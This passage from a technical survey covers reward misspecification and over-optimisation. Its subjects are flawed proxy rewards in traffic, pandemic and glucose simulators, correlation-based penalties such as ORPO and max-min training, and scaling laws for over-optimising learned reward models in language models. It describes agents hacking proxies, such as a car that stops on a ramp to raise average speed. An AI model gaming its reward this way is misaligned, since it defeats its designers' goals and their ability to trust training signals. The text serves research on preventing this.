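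The proof constructs a suitable proxy by adding independent random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. At zero pressure, the slope of the true return with respect to 1/α is the covariance of the two rewards. The noise averages out, so this covariance is the scale factor times the variance of the true return among the starting policies. It is positive as long as those policies sometimes differ in true return, so a little pressure raises the true return.

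The theorem shows that a useful proxy exists, but any particular proxy may still not be useful. In the earlier example with true rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1, the covariance is negative at the random policy, and the true return falls at every level of pressure. The guaranteed gain may also be tiny, because a smaller information budget requires a smaller scale factor.

A made-up case shows how a proxy can help at low optimisation pressure and fail completely at high pressure. Suppose a reference policy leads to one of ten ordinary outcomes 99% of the time, each with a true reward of 1. The rest of the time it leads to one of a million strange outcomes, each with a true reward of 0. The proxy adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to every outcome's true reward. Training with a KL penalty at α = 1 raises the true return from 0.99 to about 0.996. But the largest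 of a million such errors is typically about 4.9 and the largest of ten is about 1.5, so the highest proxy reward is about 4.9 among the strange outcomes and 2.5 among the ordinary ones. A policy that maximises the proxy without a KL penalty therefore almost always picks a strange outcome and earns a true reward of 0.

The result of Kwa and colleagues does not guarantee safety here, even though the errors are light-tailed and drawn independently. Ten ordinary outcomes are too few to include a one-in-a-million error, and there are so many more bad outcomes that the largest errors all belong to them.

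### Full pressure and limited pressure

The omitted-feature theorem and the catastrophe theorem both assume that the agent optimises the proxy completely. The mismatch between error and regret is also most severe under complete optimisation, although the limit on regret applies to any policy and is tighter for policies that stay closer to the data. None of these results implies that a training run that stops early will do harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell even prove that small, efficient steps raise utility if the proxy covers the attributes that currently matter most.

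Goldilocks' law and the results on heavy and light tails concern optimisation limited by a KL penalty. The heavy-tailed result is the most worrying for a designer who relies on such a penalty, because the failure it describes can occur very close to the reference policy. Unhackability belongs to neither group, because its definition does not involve training.

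## Hand-designed proxies in simulators, and training that allows for their errors

Karwowski and colleagues blended random rewards in environments small enough to solve exactly. Other researchers have written flawed rewards by hand for realistic simulators and trained neural networks on those rewards. These simulators have since become a standard test for training methods designed for proxies that contain errors.

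### Nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt used four simulators. The first models traffic in which a few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The second models a pandemic in which the policy sets the level of lockdown. The third models a patient with type 1 diabetes who needs insulin, and the fourth is the Atari game Riverraid.

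They wrote nine proxies with three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. A proxy with an ontological error replaces the intended quantity with a different one meant to capture the same idea. A proxy with a scope error measures the right kind of quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

| Simulator | Kind of error | What the proxy does | True reward falls with capability? | Abrupt change? |
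|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Misweighting | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
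| Riverraid | Misweighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Uses health risk in place of the patient's costs | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the agent's capability rather than a regularisation strength. They changed the size of its neural network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of its training. Network sizes spanned two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. For four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some level of capability, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

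The clearest example is a self-driving car that has to merge onto a motorway. The true reward depends on commute times and the proxy on average speed. Small networks learn to merge, but larger ones stop the car on the ramp because merging slows the more numerous cars already on the motorway. Suppose ten cars travel at 25 metres per second if the eleventh stays on the ramp, and all eleven travel at 20 if it merges. Average speed is 20 with the merge and 250/11, or about 22.7, without it. The proxy therefore favours stopping on the ramp, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

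Few useful strategies lie between merging and stopping, so a gradual increase in capability can produce a sudden drop in true reward. This resembles the switch between corners of the polytope, although the experiments did not test that explanation. A series of tests on weaker agents may give a designer no warning of the drop.

The results show that plausible hand-written errors can be harmless and that the size of an error in the formula is a poor guide to its effect, though five failures in nine proxies is not a general failure rate. Three of the four harmless proxies were misweighted, but so was the harmful proxy that under-penalised lane changes.

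Pan and colleagues also suggested using a detector that compares an unknown policy with a trusted one to decide whether the unknown one is misaligned. Their simple detectors compared the two policies' action probabilities. These worked fairly well for some proxies but no better than guessing for others, which is an early sign that policies with similar action probabilities can lead to very different outcomes.

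### Correlation under a reference policy

Almost no useful proxy is unhackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a looser standard based on how designers seem to work. A designer imagines ordinary behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the goal when agents behave that way. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally, because human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely.

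The definition needs a reference policy, such as a model of human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues use the version of the occupancy measure that sums to 1, written μ, so returns are average rewards per step. Let J₀ and J₁ be the true and proxy returns, and let σ₀ and σ₁ be the standard deviations of the two rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The standardised rewards are

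Z₀ = (R₀ − J₀(π_ref)) / σ₀ and Z₁ = (R₁ − J₁(π_ref)) / σ₁

The proxy is r-correlated if the average of Z₀Z₁ under the reference policy equals r, where r > 0. This definition does not restrict the proxy in places the reference policy never visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

In the three-action example with a uniform reference policy, r is 0.67. Always choosing A earns a true reward of 0.3, less than the reference's 0.43, so it counts as hacking. If the true reward of A were 0.6 instead, the true return would still peak and fall along the softmax path, but it would end at 0.6, above the 0.53 that the reference would then earn. This would be over-optimisation without hacking in this sense. The threshold is practical because a designer whose trained policy does worse than the reference could have used the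 reference instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments: the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, a language model, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid, the proxy gives a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered. In all five environments, proxy and true reward were positively correlated under the reference policy, but training on the proxy alone broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than the reference policy's.

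### Deriving the penalty

The correlation r limits how much damage a policy can do if it stays close to the reference. To see why, split the standardised proxy into two parts:

Z₁ = rZ₀ + e

The error e averages zero under the reference policy, is uncorrelated with Z₀ and has variance 1 − r². Under a new policy π, the average of Z₁ is r times the average of Z₀, plus the average of e. The only unknown is how much π can raise the average of e.

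Since e averages zero under the reference, its average under π is the sum of (μ_π − μ_ref)e over all states and actions. Write each term as a product of √μ_ref · e and (μ_π − μ_ref)/√μ_ref. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a sum of products is at most the product of the two root sums of squares. For the first factor, the sum of squares is 1 − r². For the second it is

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

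which is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The average error is therefore at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. A designer can't observe the left side but can raise the right side. Multiplying through by constants gives the training objective J₁(π) − c√χ², with c = σ₁√(1 − r²). The penalty is zero for a perfectly correlated proxy and approaches σ₁ per unit of √χ² as the correlation falls towards zero.

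The right side of the bound is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises the right side can't do worse than the reference. This rules out hacking but doesn't guarantee improvement. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In one of them, most of the proxy's variation comes from the starting state, which no policy can change. Potential gains are then small relative to the proxy's standard deviation, and the penalty outweighs them.

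They also show that the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². This factor is 0.38 at r = 0.67 but only 0.15 at r = 0.3. A designer with a weak proxy can therefore be sure of only a small gain, even if the actual gain is large.

### Why not penalise action probabilities?

Language-model training usually applies a KL penalty to the policy's action probabilities. This is easier to compute than a penalty on occupancies, but in a long task, small changes in each action can add up to a completely different situation.

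Suppose a controller repeatedly gives a patient slightly more or slightly less insulin than planned. The reference policy does each half the time, so the deviations mostly cancel. A policy trained to save money gives the lower dose 60% of the time. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices averages only 0.02 per step, however long the task lasts. After 400 steps, the second policy has typically given 80 more low doses than high ones. The reference policy would produce an excess that large about once in 30,000 runs, and the χ² divergence between the two distributions of the patient's state is about 6.5 million.

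Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version of this. For every correlation r below 1 and nearly any penalty on action probabilities, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true return than the reference policy. The difference disappears when there is only one decision, as when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, but not when the model uses tools over many turns.

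The other change is from a KL penalty to a χ² penalty. If a policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference, a χ² penalty weights it by 1,000, while a KL penalty weights it by log 1,000, or about 6.9. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, the policy's move onto extremely rare outputs has a KL divergence of only 0.02 but a χ² divergence of a million. However, the error distribution in that example has infinite variance, so the correlation r is undefined, and requiring a correlation therefore excludes the proxies that are hardest to control.

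### Results against unregularised training

The training algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between updating a discriminator and training the policy. The discriminator is of the kind described earlier and estimates the ratio μ_π/μ_ref. The policy's reward is the proxy minus a multiple of that ratio.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained each version with five random seeds and reported the median true return:

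| Environment | Reference | Proxy alone | Best action penalty | χ² penalty on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as action penalty | Not tried |

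In the simulators, training on the proxy alone produced policies much worse than the reference policy. In traffic, the true return was 25 times as negative as the reference policy's. Every kind of penalty prevented most of this damage, so the choice of penalty mainly affects how much a policy improves on the reference. In the glucose simulator, the occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while action penalties achieved none. In traffic, action penalties did nearly as well as the occupancy penalty. In the pandemic simulator, even the occupancy penalty achieved only 11% of the improvement.

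The advantage of χ² over KL is less clear. When both penalties were applied to state-action occupancies, χ² scored much higher in the tomato grid (9.17 against 6.86) but only slightly higher elsewhere. The best result for the pandemic, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states alone. In the tomato grid, the penalised policy beat the policy trained on the true reward, so the last column shows what the training algorithm achieved, not the highest possible reward.

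These figures make every method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because they come from whichever penalty strength gave the highest true return, and a designer can't choose the strength that way. The glucose results also can't be compared with the earlier ones from the same simulator. Pan and colleagues used the patient's costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used health as the true reward and the cost of insulin as the proxy.

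### Training against the worst possible reward

The ORPO bound is safe but not exact. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng, replaces it with the exact worst case. For any given policy, an adversary picks the true reward on which the policy does worst, among all those that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Training maximises the policy's performance against that choice, which makes this a max-min problem.

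The adversary's choice has a closed form. Any standardised candidate for the true reward can be written as

rZ₁ + √(1 − r²) W

where W averages zero under the reference policy, has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let P be the average of Z₁ under the new policy, which is the proxy gain in standard deviations. The first part of the candidate then contributes rP whatever the adversary does, so only W is free.

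The average of W under the new policy equals the covariance, under the reference, of W with the ratio μ_π/μ_ref. That ratio has variance χ². The part of it that lines up with the proxy accounts for P² of the variance, and W can't be correlated with that part. The adversary does the most harm by pointing W directly against the rest, which gives

worst-case true gain = rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

The penalty now applies only to movement that the proxy gain does not explain. ORPO also penalises movement straight towards higher proxy reward, which makes its bound looser.

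The three-action example with a uniform reference is a good check. In it, r = 0.67 and the true reward has a standard deviation of 0.42.

| Policy | Proxy gain P | √χ² | ORPO bound | Worst case | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 52.6%, B 47.4% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Always A | 0.82 | 1.41 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Always B | 0.59 | 1.41 | −0.69 | −0.56 | 1.35 |

Steepest ascent reaches the edge of the triangle at the policy in the top row. Its χ² equals P², so the penalty is zero and the worst case is rP, or 0.47. At A, the worst case again equals the actual gain. With three actions, only two standardised rewards have the right correlation with the proxy, and the true reward is the one under which A does badly. The other is the earlier variant with rewards of 0.94, 0.12 and 0, under which B is a poor choice.

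This explains the last row. Always choosing B is the best policy, but a designer who knows only the proxy and r can't tell the two candidates apart. The max-min policy is therefore exactly at the edge point, with a true return of 0.632. The ORPO objective has its maximum slightly further along the edge, at 54% A, with a true return of 0.625. Both policies avoid the fall to 0.30 but can't reach 1.

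A better reference policy lessens this drawback. If the reference picks B 80% of the time and the other actions 10% each, r is 0.73 and the max-min policy picks B 88% of the time and A 12%. The true return rises from 0.83 to 0.91.

### When the designer knows the features

An adversary that can choose any reward with the required correlation may choose an absurd one. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider true rewards that are weighted sums of known features. For traffic, the features might be speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary then chooses only the weights, which can't be negative and must still give the required correlation.

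To find the worst weights quickly, the method first transforms the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance under the reference policy. The adversary's best response then has a simple formula, with any negative weight set to zero. This step seems to change the problem slightly, because each transformed feature is a mixture of the original ones, so a positive weight on it can imply a negative weight on an original feature.

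The weights the adversary chooses are meant to show a designer which parts of the proxy are vulnerable, but they can be hard to interpret. During training in the traffic simulator, the adversary put most weight on acceleration and almost none on the distance between cars. In the evaluation of the finished policy, distance had the largest weight and acceleration the smallest. The two sets may refer to different versions of the features, but a designer repairing the proxy would draw opposite conclusions from them.

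### What the caution costs

Liu and colleagues compared the max-min method with ORPO in the same five environments. They standardised all rewards so that the reference policy scores 0:

| Environment | True return, ORPO | True return, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
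| Tomato grid | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min policy, which was trained to maximise its worst-case reward, has a better worst case than ORPO in every environment. On the true reward, its gain is smaller than ORPO's by 25% in traffic, 27% in the tomato grid and 35% with the language model. It does better than ORPO in the pandemic simulator, because ORPO ended below the reference policy there. ORPO's result in that simulator counts as reward hacking under the definition ORPO is based on, and it conflicts with the modest improvement in the original ORPO experiments.

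Much of the lost reward comes from a better discriminator, not from the max-min objective. Liu and colleagues noticed that the original ORPO code gives the discriminator only a few updates per round, so its estimates of the ratio μ_π/μ_ref are poor. When they retrained ORPO with the longer schedule their own method uses, its true return dropped to 10.3 in traffic and 4.0 in the tomato grid, both below the max-min policy's. An accurate discriminator detects more unusual behaviour, which makes the same penalty stricter. The retrained ORPO policy's worst case in the tomato grid was −1.1, better than the max-min policy's.

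The reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0, since it has neither a proxy gain nor any divergence from itself. Every max-min policy in the table has a negative worst case, which would be impossible if training had maximised the objective. None of these policies therefore has the promised guarantee of matching the reference under every correlated reward, although each beat the reference on the true reward in the experiment.

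The linear policy, trained with known features, earned a true return of 16.5 in traffic and 3.7 in the pandemic simulator, about level with ORPO in traffic and well above it in the pandemic. When the adversary could only change the weights on the proxy's features, the policy's worst case was positive in both simulators, at 0.20 and 0.65. The worst case fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary could use the features of the true reward, some of which had played no part in training, so the extra safety depends on the designer having listed the right features.

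In a less pessimistic test, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights at each of several correlations and scored every policy on all of them. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the max-min policy had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This result is probably the best evidence for the method, because it doesn't assume that the true reward is the worst one possible.

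### The worst case over an angle

The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues guards against every reward within an angle θ of the proxy, and its worst case has the same form. Let d now be the whole change in the occupancy measure since the start of training, at an angle δ to the projected proxy. For rewards of length 1, the worst-case gain is

‖d‖ cos(δ + θ) = cos θ × ‖d‖ cos δ − sin θ × ‖d‖ sin δ

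The term ‖d‖ cos δ is the proxy gain, and ‖d‖ sin δ is the movement at right angles to the proxy. Replacing cos θ with r and distance with √χ² gives the max-min objective. In the three-action example with a uniform reference, the two expressions are identical, so the max-min policy is the same as the policy at the point where early stopping would have ended training.

The early-stopping rule applies this test to each step along the path that training takes, while the max-min method applies it to the whole policy, so the policy can leave that path if another direction is safer.

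They also measure distance differently. The angle weights all states and actions equally, the correlation weights them by how often the reference policy visits them, and χ² heavily penalises movement towards behaviour that is rare under that policy.

The angle has the advantage that potential shaping does not change it. Adding shaping to a proxy can, however, raise or lower the correlation r, and with it the strength of the penalty, so two designers with equivalent proxies could end up with different policies.

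### Choosing r

In the three-action example, the exact value of r hardly matters. The max-min policy is the same for any assumed r up to 0.996, and above that it always picks A. The choice of r can matter much more in larger problems.

In the snake farm example with 99 ordinary actions, if the reference policy farms snakes once in 10,000 actions, the correlation is 0.9992. For a policy that always farms, P is about 2 and √χ² is about 100. The weight √(1 − r²) is 0.04, so the worst case is roughly 2 − 4, or −2, which is the actual loss. The method works because it attributes all of the missing 0.0008 to the farm. But if a designer estimated r from a sample with no farming, the estimate would be 1 and the penalty would disappear, just as the stopping rule fails when the estimated angle is 0°.

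Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to select the best r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case result. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the tomato grid and the language model. This method doesn't use the true reward, whereas tuning ORPO does.

Low values of r gave more robust policies, even when the real correlation was high. In traffic, policies trained at r = 0.3 and r = 0.9 were evaluated against adversaries with correlations from 0.1 to 0.9. When the correlation was 0.9, the policy trained at 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330, compared with −22 for the policy trained at 0.3. With exact optimisation, the policy trained at 0.9 would have done better. The policy trained at 0.3 probably did better because its stronger penalty kept it where the discriminator's estimates were reliable.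 A designer who is unsure about r therefore has some reason to guess low, though the gain will be smaller if the proxy is in fact good.

### What the reference policy never does

Correlation gives no information about actions that the reference policy never takes. Suppose that the reference in the three-action example chooses only B and C. The proxy rewards are 0.9 and 0 and the true rewards are 1 and 0, so the correlation r is 1. The theorem still holds, because it applies only to policies that stay within the reference's behaviour, which excludes A. But at r = 1 the penalty has zero weight, so a training algorithm that relied on the penalty alone to stay within that behaviour would move to A. It would earn a true reward of 0.3, less than the 0.5 that the reference earns if it splits evenly between B and C.

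The opposite gap reduces performance rather than safety. If the reference chooses only A and C, the correlation is again 1, and the method correctly ranks A above C. But it can't select B, the best action, because giving B any nonzero probability makes the χ² divergence infinite.

In the traffic experiment, Liu and colleagues found that 0.04% of ORPO's occupancy was on states and actions that never appeared in their samples from the reference policy. Longer discriminator training reduced this to 0.02%, and the max-min policy had none. In the tomato grid, the shares were 0.025% for ORPO and 0.001% for max-min. An adversary may assign any reward to these states and actions, so even 0.001% can matter. The reported worst cases leave out the runs that contained them, which makes the results more favourable than the definition allows.

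In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator flagged nothing as unseen for any policy. Liu and colleagues suspect it may have failed to recognise rare events. Their bound on its error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The estimate is therefore likely to be least accurate for rare behaviour, where an accurate penalty matters most.

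## Over-optimisation of learned reward models in language models

Researchers could write the true rewards for the simulators in the last section as formulas. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question, so language-model experiments use the score of a gold reward model as the true reward. Gold scores cost little, and the same answer always gets the same score, so an experimenter can collect them at every stage of training, which would be far too expensive with human raters.

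### From gold scores to a proxy

To generate the proxy, the experimenter has a language model write pairs of answers to the same prompts, scores both answers with the gold model, and records only which one scored higher. A second reward model, usually much smaller, then learns to predict those labels. It gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that the first answer wins:

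P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as likely as possible. The trained reward model is the proxy, and in the basic design it stays fixed from then on.

A label records which of two answers is better, but not by how much. In the three-action example, true rewards of 0.3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give the labels "B beats A", "B beats C" and "A beats C". The proxy with scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 predicts the last two correctly. It gives A a 52% chance of beating B, which is only a small error, but it leads a fully optimised policy to choose A instead of B.

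Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this procedure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to make what were probably the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in language models. All their models came from the GPT-3 family. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, the gold model had 6 billion, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, however small the gap, so the labels did not distinguish close pairs from obvious ones. They rescaled the proxy scores afterwards to correct for this.

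### KL divergence as a measure of pressure

An experimenter can optimise against the finished proxy in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring of n answers without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning, with an algorithm such as PPO, updates the language model's parameters.

KL divergence from the starting model puts both on one scale. For best-of-n, it depends only on n. Rank every answer the model might give by proxy score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n has density n uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. The KL divergence is therefore

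∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4, this is 1.39 − 0.75, or 0.64. It is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so when n is large, each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie, which is reasonable for long texts but not for short lists. In the three-action example, best-of-n starts from equal probabilities and ends up always choosing A as n grows, so its KL divergence can't exceed log 3, or about 1.1. The true return is 0.43 at n = 1, peaks at 0.50 at n = 2, and drops to 0.33 by n = 8. The softmax policy reached 0.58. Best-of-n does worse because it uses only the order of the proxy scores, so it favours A over B as strongly as if A's score were much higher.

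KL divergence is less reliable for comparing different methods. Suppose the starting model opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly". A policy that always opens with "Sure" has a KL divergence of at least log 2, or 0.69, even if its answers are no better or worse. Ten independent habits of this kind add up to 6.9, which is more than the KL divergence from picking the best of 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually peaked at a higher gold score.

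### The curves of 2022

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing, which is over-optimisation in the strict sense. Gao and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, R the gain in gold score over the starting model, and a and b constants to be fitted:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

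The constants differ between the two methods. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning gain peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Reinforcement learning therefore loses its gains more slowly, relative to its peak distance.

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 (invented values) in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks 1.25 standard deviations above its starting value, at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain would not disappear until a KL divergence of 25, which needs about 200 billion answers per prompt. With constants like these, someone using best-of-n would waste a lot of computing long before doing worse than the original model.

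Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it probably doesn't hold there. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but this extrapolated worse. The best-of-n and reinforcement learning formulas must also both fail when d is large enough, because they allow the gold score to fall without limit, while answers of limited length have a lowest possible score.

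The same reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better in place of a gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not fix over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

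### Bigger proxies, more data, larger policies

Larger proxies led to higher peaks. For best-of-n, a and b both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a stayed nearly the same and b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b can have a large effect. With a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak by about a third and moves it from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5.

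More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies did not pass this threshold with far fewer comparisons. Other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding, so they thought it might be specific to their set-up. They also checked whether the small datasets allowed too little training. Training on the same data four times did not improve the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially.

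Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not over-optimise more. Their 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In the simulators of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, more capable agents often earned less true reward. One possible reason is that the language models could already follow instructions before training on the proxy, while Pan's agents learned their whole task from it. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, which is hardly enough to establish that size doesn't matter.

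### What kind of error bends the curve

Gao and colleagues interpret the two constants with the help of a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the simplest kind, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy:

var(gold) / (var(gold) + var(noise))

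When the gold score and the proxy's noise have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average on gold. Part of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Such noise can make the gold curve rise more slowly but can't make it fall.

The fall in gold score therefore needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even where more words no longer help. On this reading, a mainly reflects ordinary noise and b reflects how badly the proxy misjudges unfamiliar answers. A fall in b with proxy size would then mean that larger proxies are more robust.

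This explanation is plausible, but the experiments fitted the curves and did not test it directly. It is consistent with the earlier theoretical result that independent, light-tailed errors never make the true return fall under KL-penalised training. These proxies' errors must therefore violate at least one of those conditions.

### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without an explicit KL penalty. When they added one, training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as before, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at each divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

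The theory of KL-regularised training explains the higher proxy score. When a model gives one answer per prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is the maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy with the starting model replacing the uniform policy. This policy, called an exponential tilt, reweights each answer's starting probability in proportion to exp(r/α), where r is the proxy score. No other policy with the same KL divergence has a higher proxy return, because it would then also score higher on the penalised objective. Whether the extra proxy reward increases gold reward depends on the proxy's errors, and in these experiments it did not.

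Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, so their runs without a KL penalty still constrained the policy somewhat.

Best-of-n is also an exponential tilt. Its density is proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, or exp((n − 1) log u), so it is the policy that KL-regularised training would produce if the reward were log u, the logarithm of the proxy percentile, and α were 1/(n − 1). This reward is almost flat near the top percentiles. At n = 100, best-of-n favours an answer at the 99.9th percentile only about 2.5 times as much as one at the 99th, however far apart their proxy scores are. When KL-regularised training uses the raw score as its reward, an enormous score can outweigh any difference in starting probability, which is why heavy-tailed errors are so dangerous for that method.

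### The 2026 revision

Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer models in September 2026 to find out how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, which the 2022 formulas leave out.

| | 2022 experiments | 2026 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gold model | 6 billion parameters | 70 billion |
| Proxies | 3 million to 3 billion | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion |
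| Training comparisons | Up to 90,000 | 600 to 300,000 |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 60,000 | 8,192 |
| Other optimiser | Reinforcement learning with PPO | Exponential tilt of sampled answers |
| Quantity the formula describes | Gold score at each KL divergence | Highest gold score for each amount of data |

Their formula for the gain in gold score, roughly √min(log M, K) for M comparisons and an allowed KL divergence of K, comes from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain can't exceed

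σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K applies even to a perfect proxy. At a KL divergence of 5.9, it is 3.44σ. Using a perfect proxy to pick the best of 1,000 answers gives the same KL divergence and gains 3.24σ on average, so the limit is fairly tight. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one earns only the average reward. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected reward of the best relevant answer among those 2M. With p = 1, the limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, an increase of only 37% for 500 times as much data.

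The experiments trained each proxy on a different number of comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that any n up to 8,192 achieved. A straight line in √log M fitted these peaks well, but one in log M fitted almost as well because the two are nearly proportional over this range. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. With noisy labels, √log M explained only about 95% or 96% of the variation, below the range quoted in the abstract, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The experiments rule out growth in proportion to M or √M much more convincingly than they establish √log M as the correct form.

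Proxies trained on more data were also trained for longer. Each update used 600 comparisons, and the proxy went through the data only once, so the smallest dataset gave it one update on answers to two prompts, while the largest gave it 500 updates on answers to 1,000 prompts. Gao and colleagues had separated the effect of data from that of training time by repeating the data, but the 2026 experiments did not. Some of the improvement at the low end may therefore come from longer training or a wider range of prompts rather than from the number of comparisons.

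### Where the old and new laws disagree

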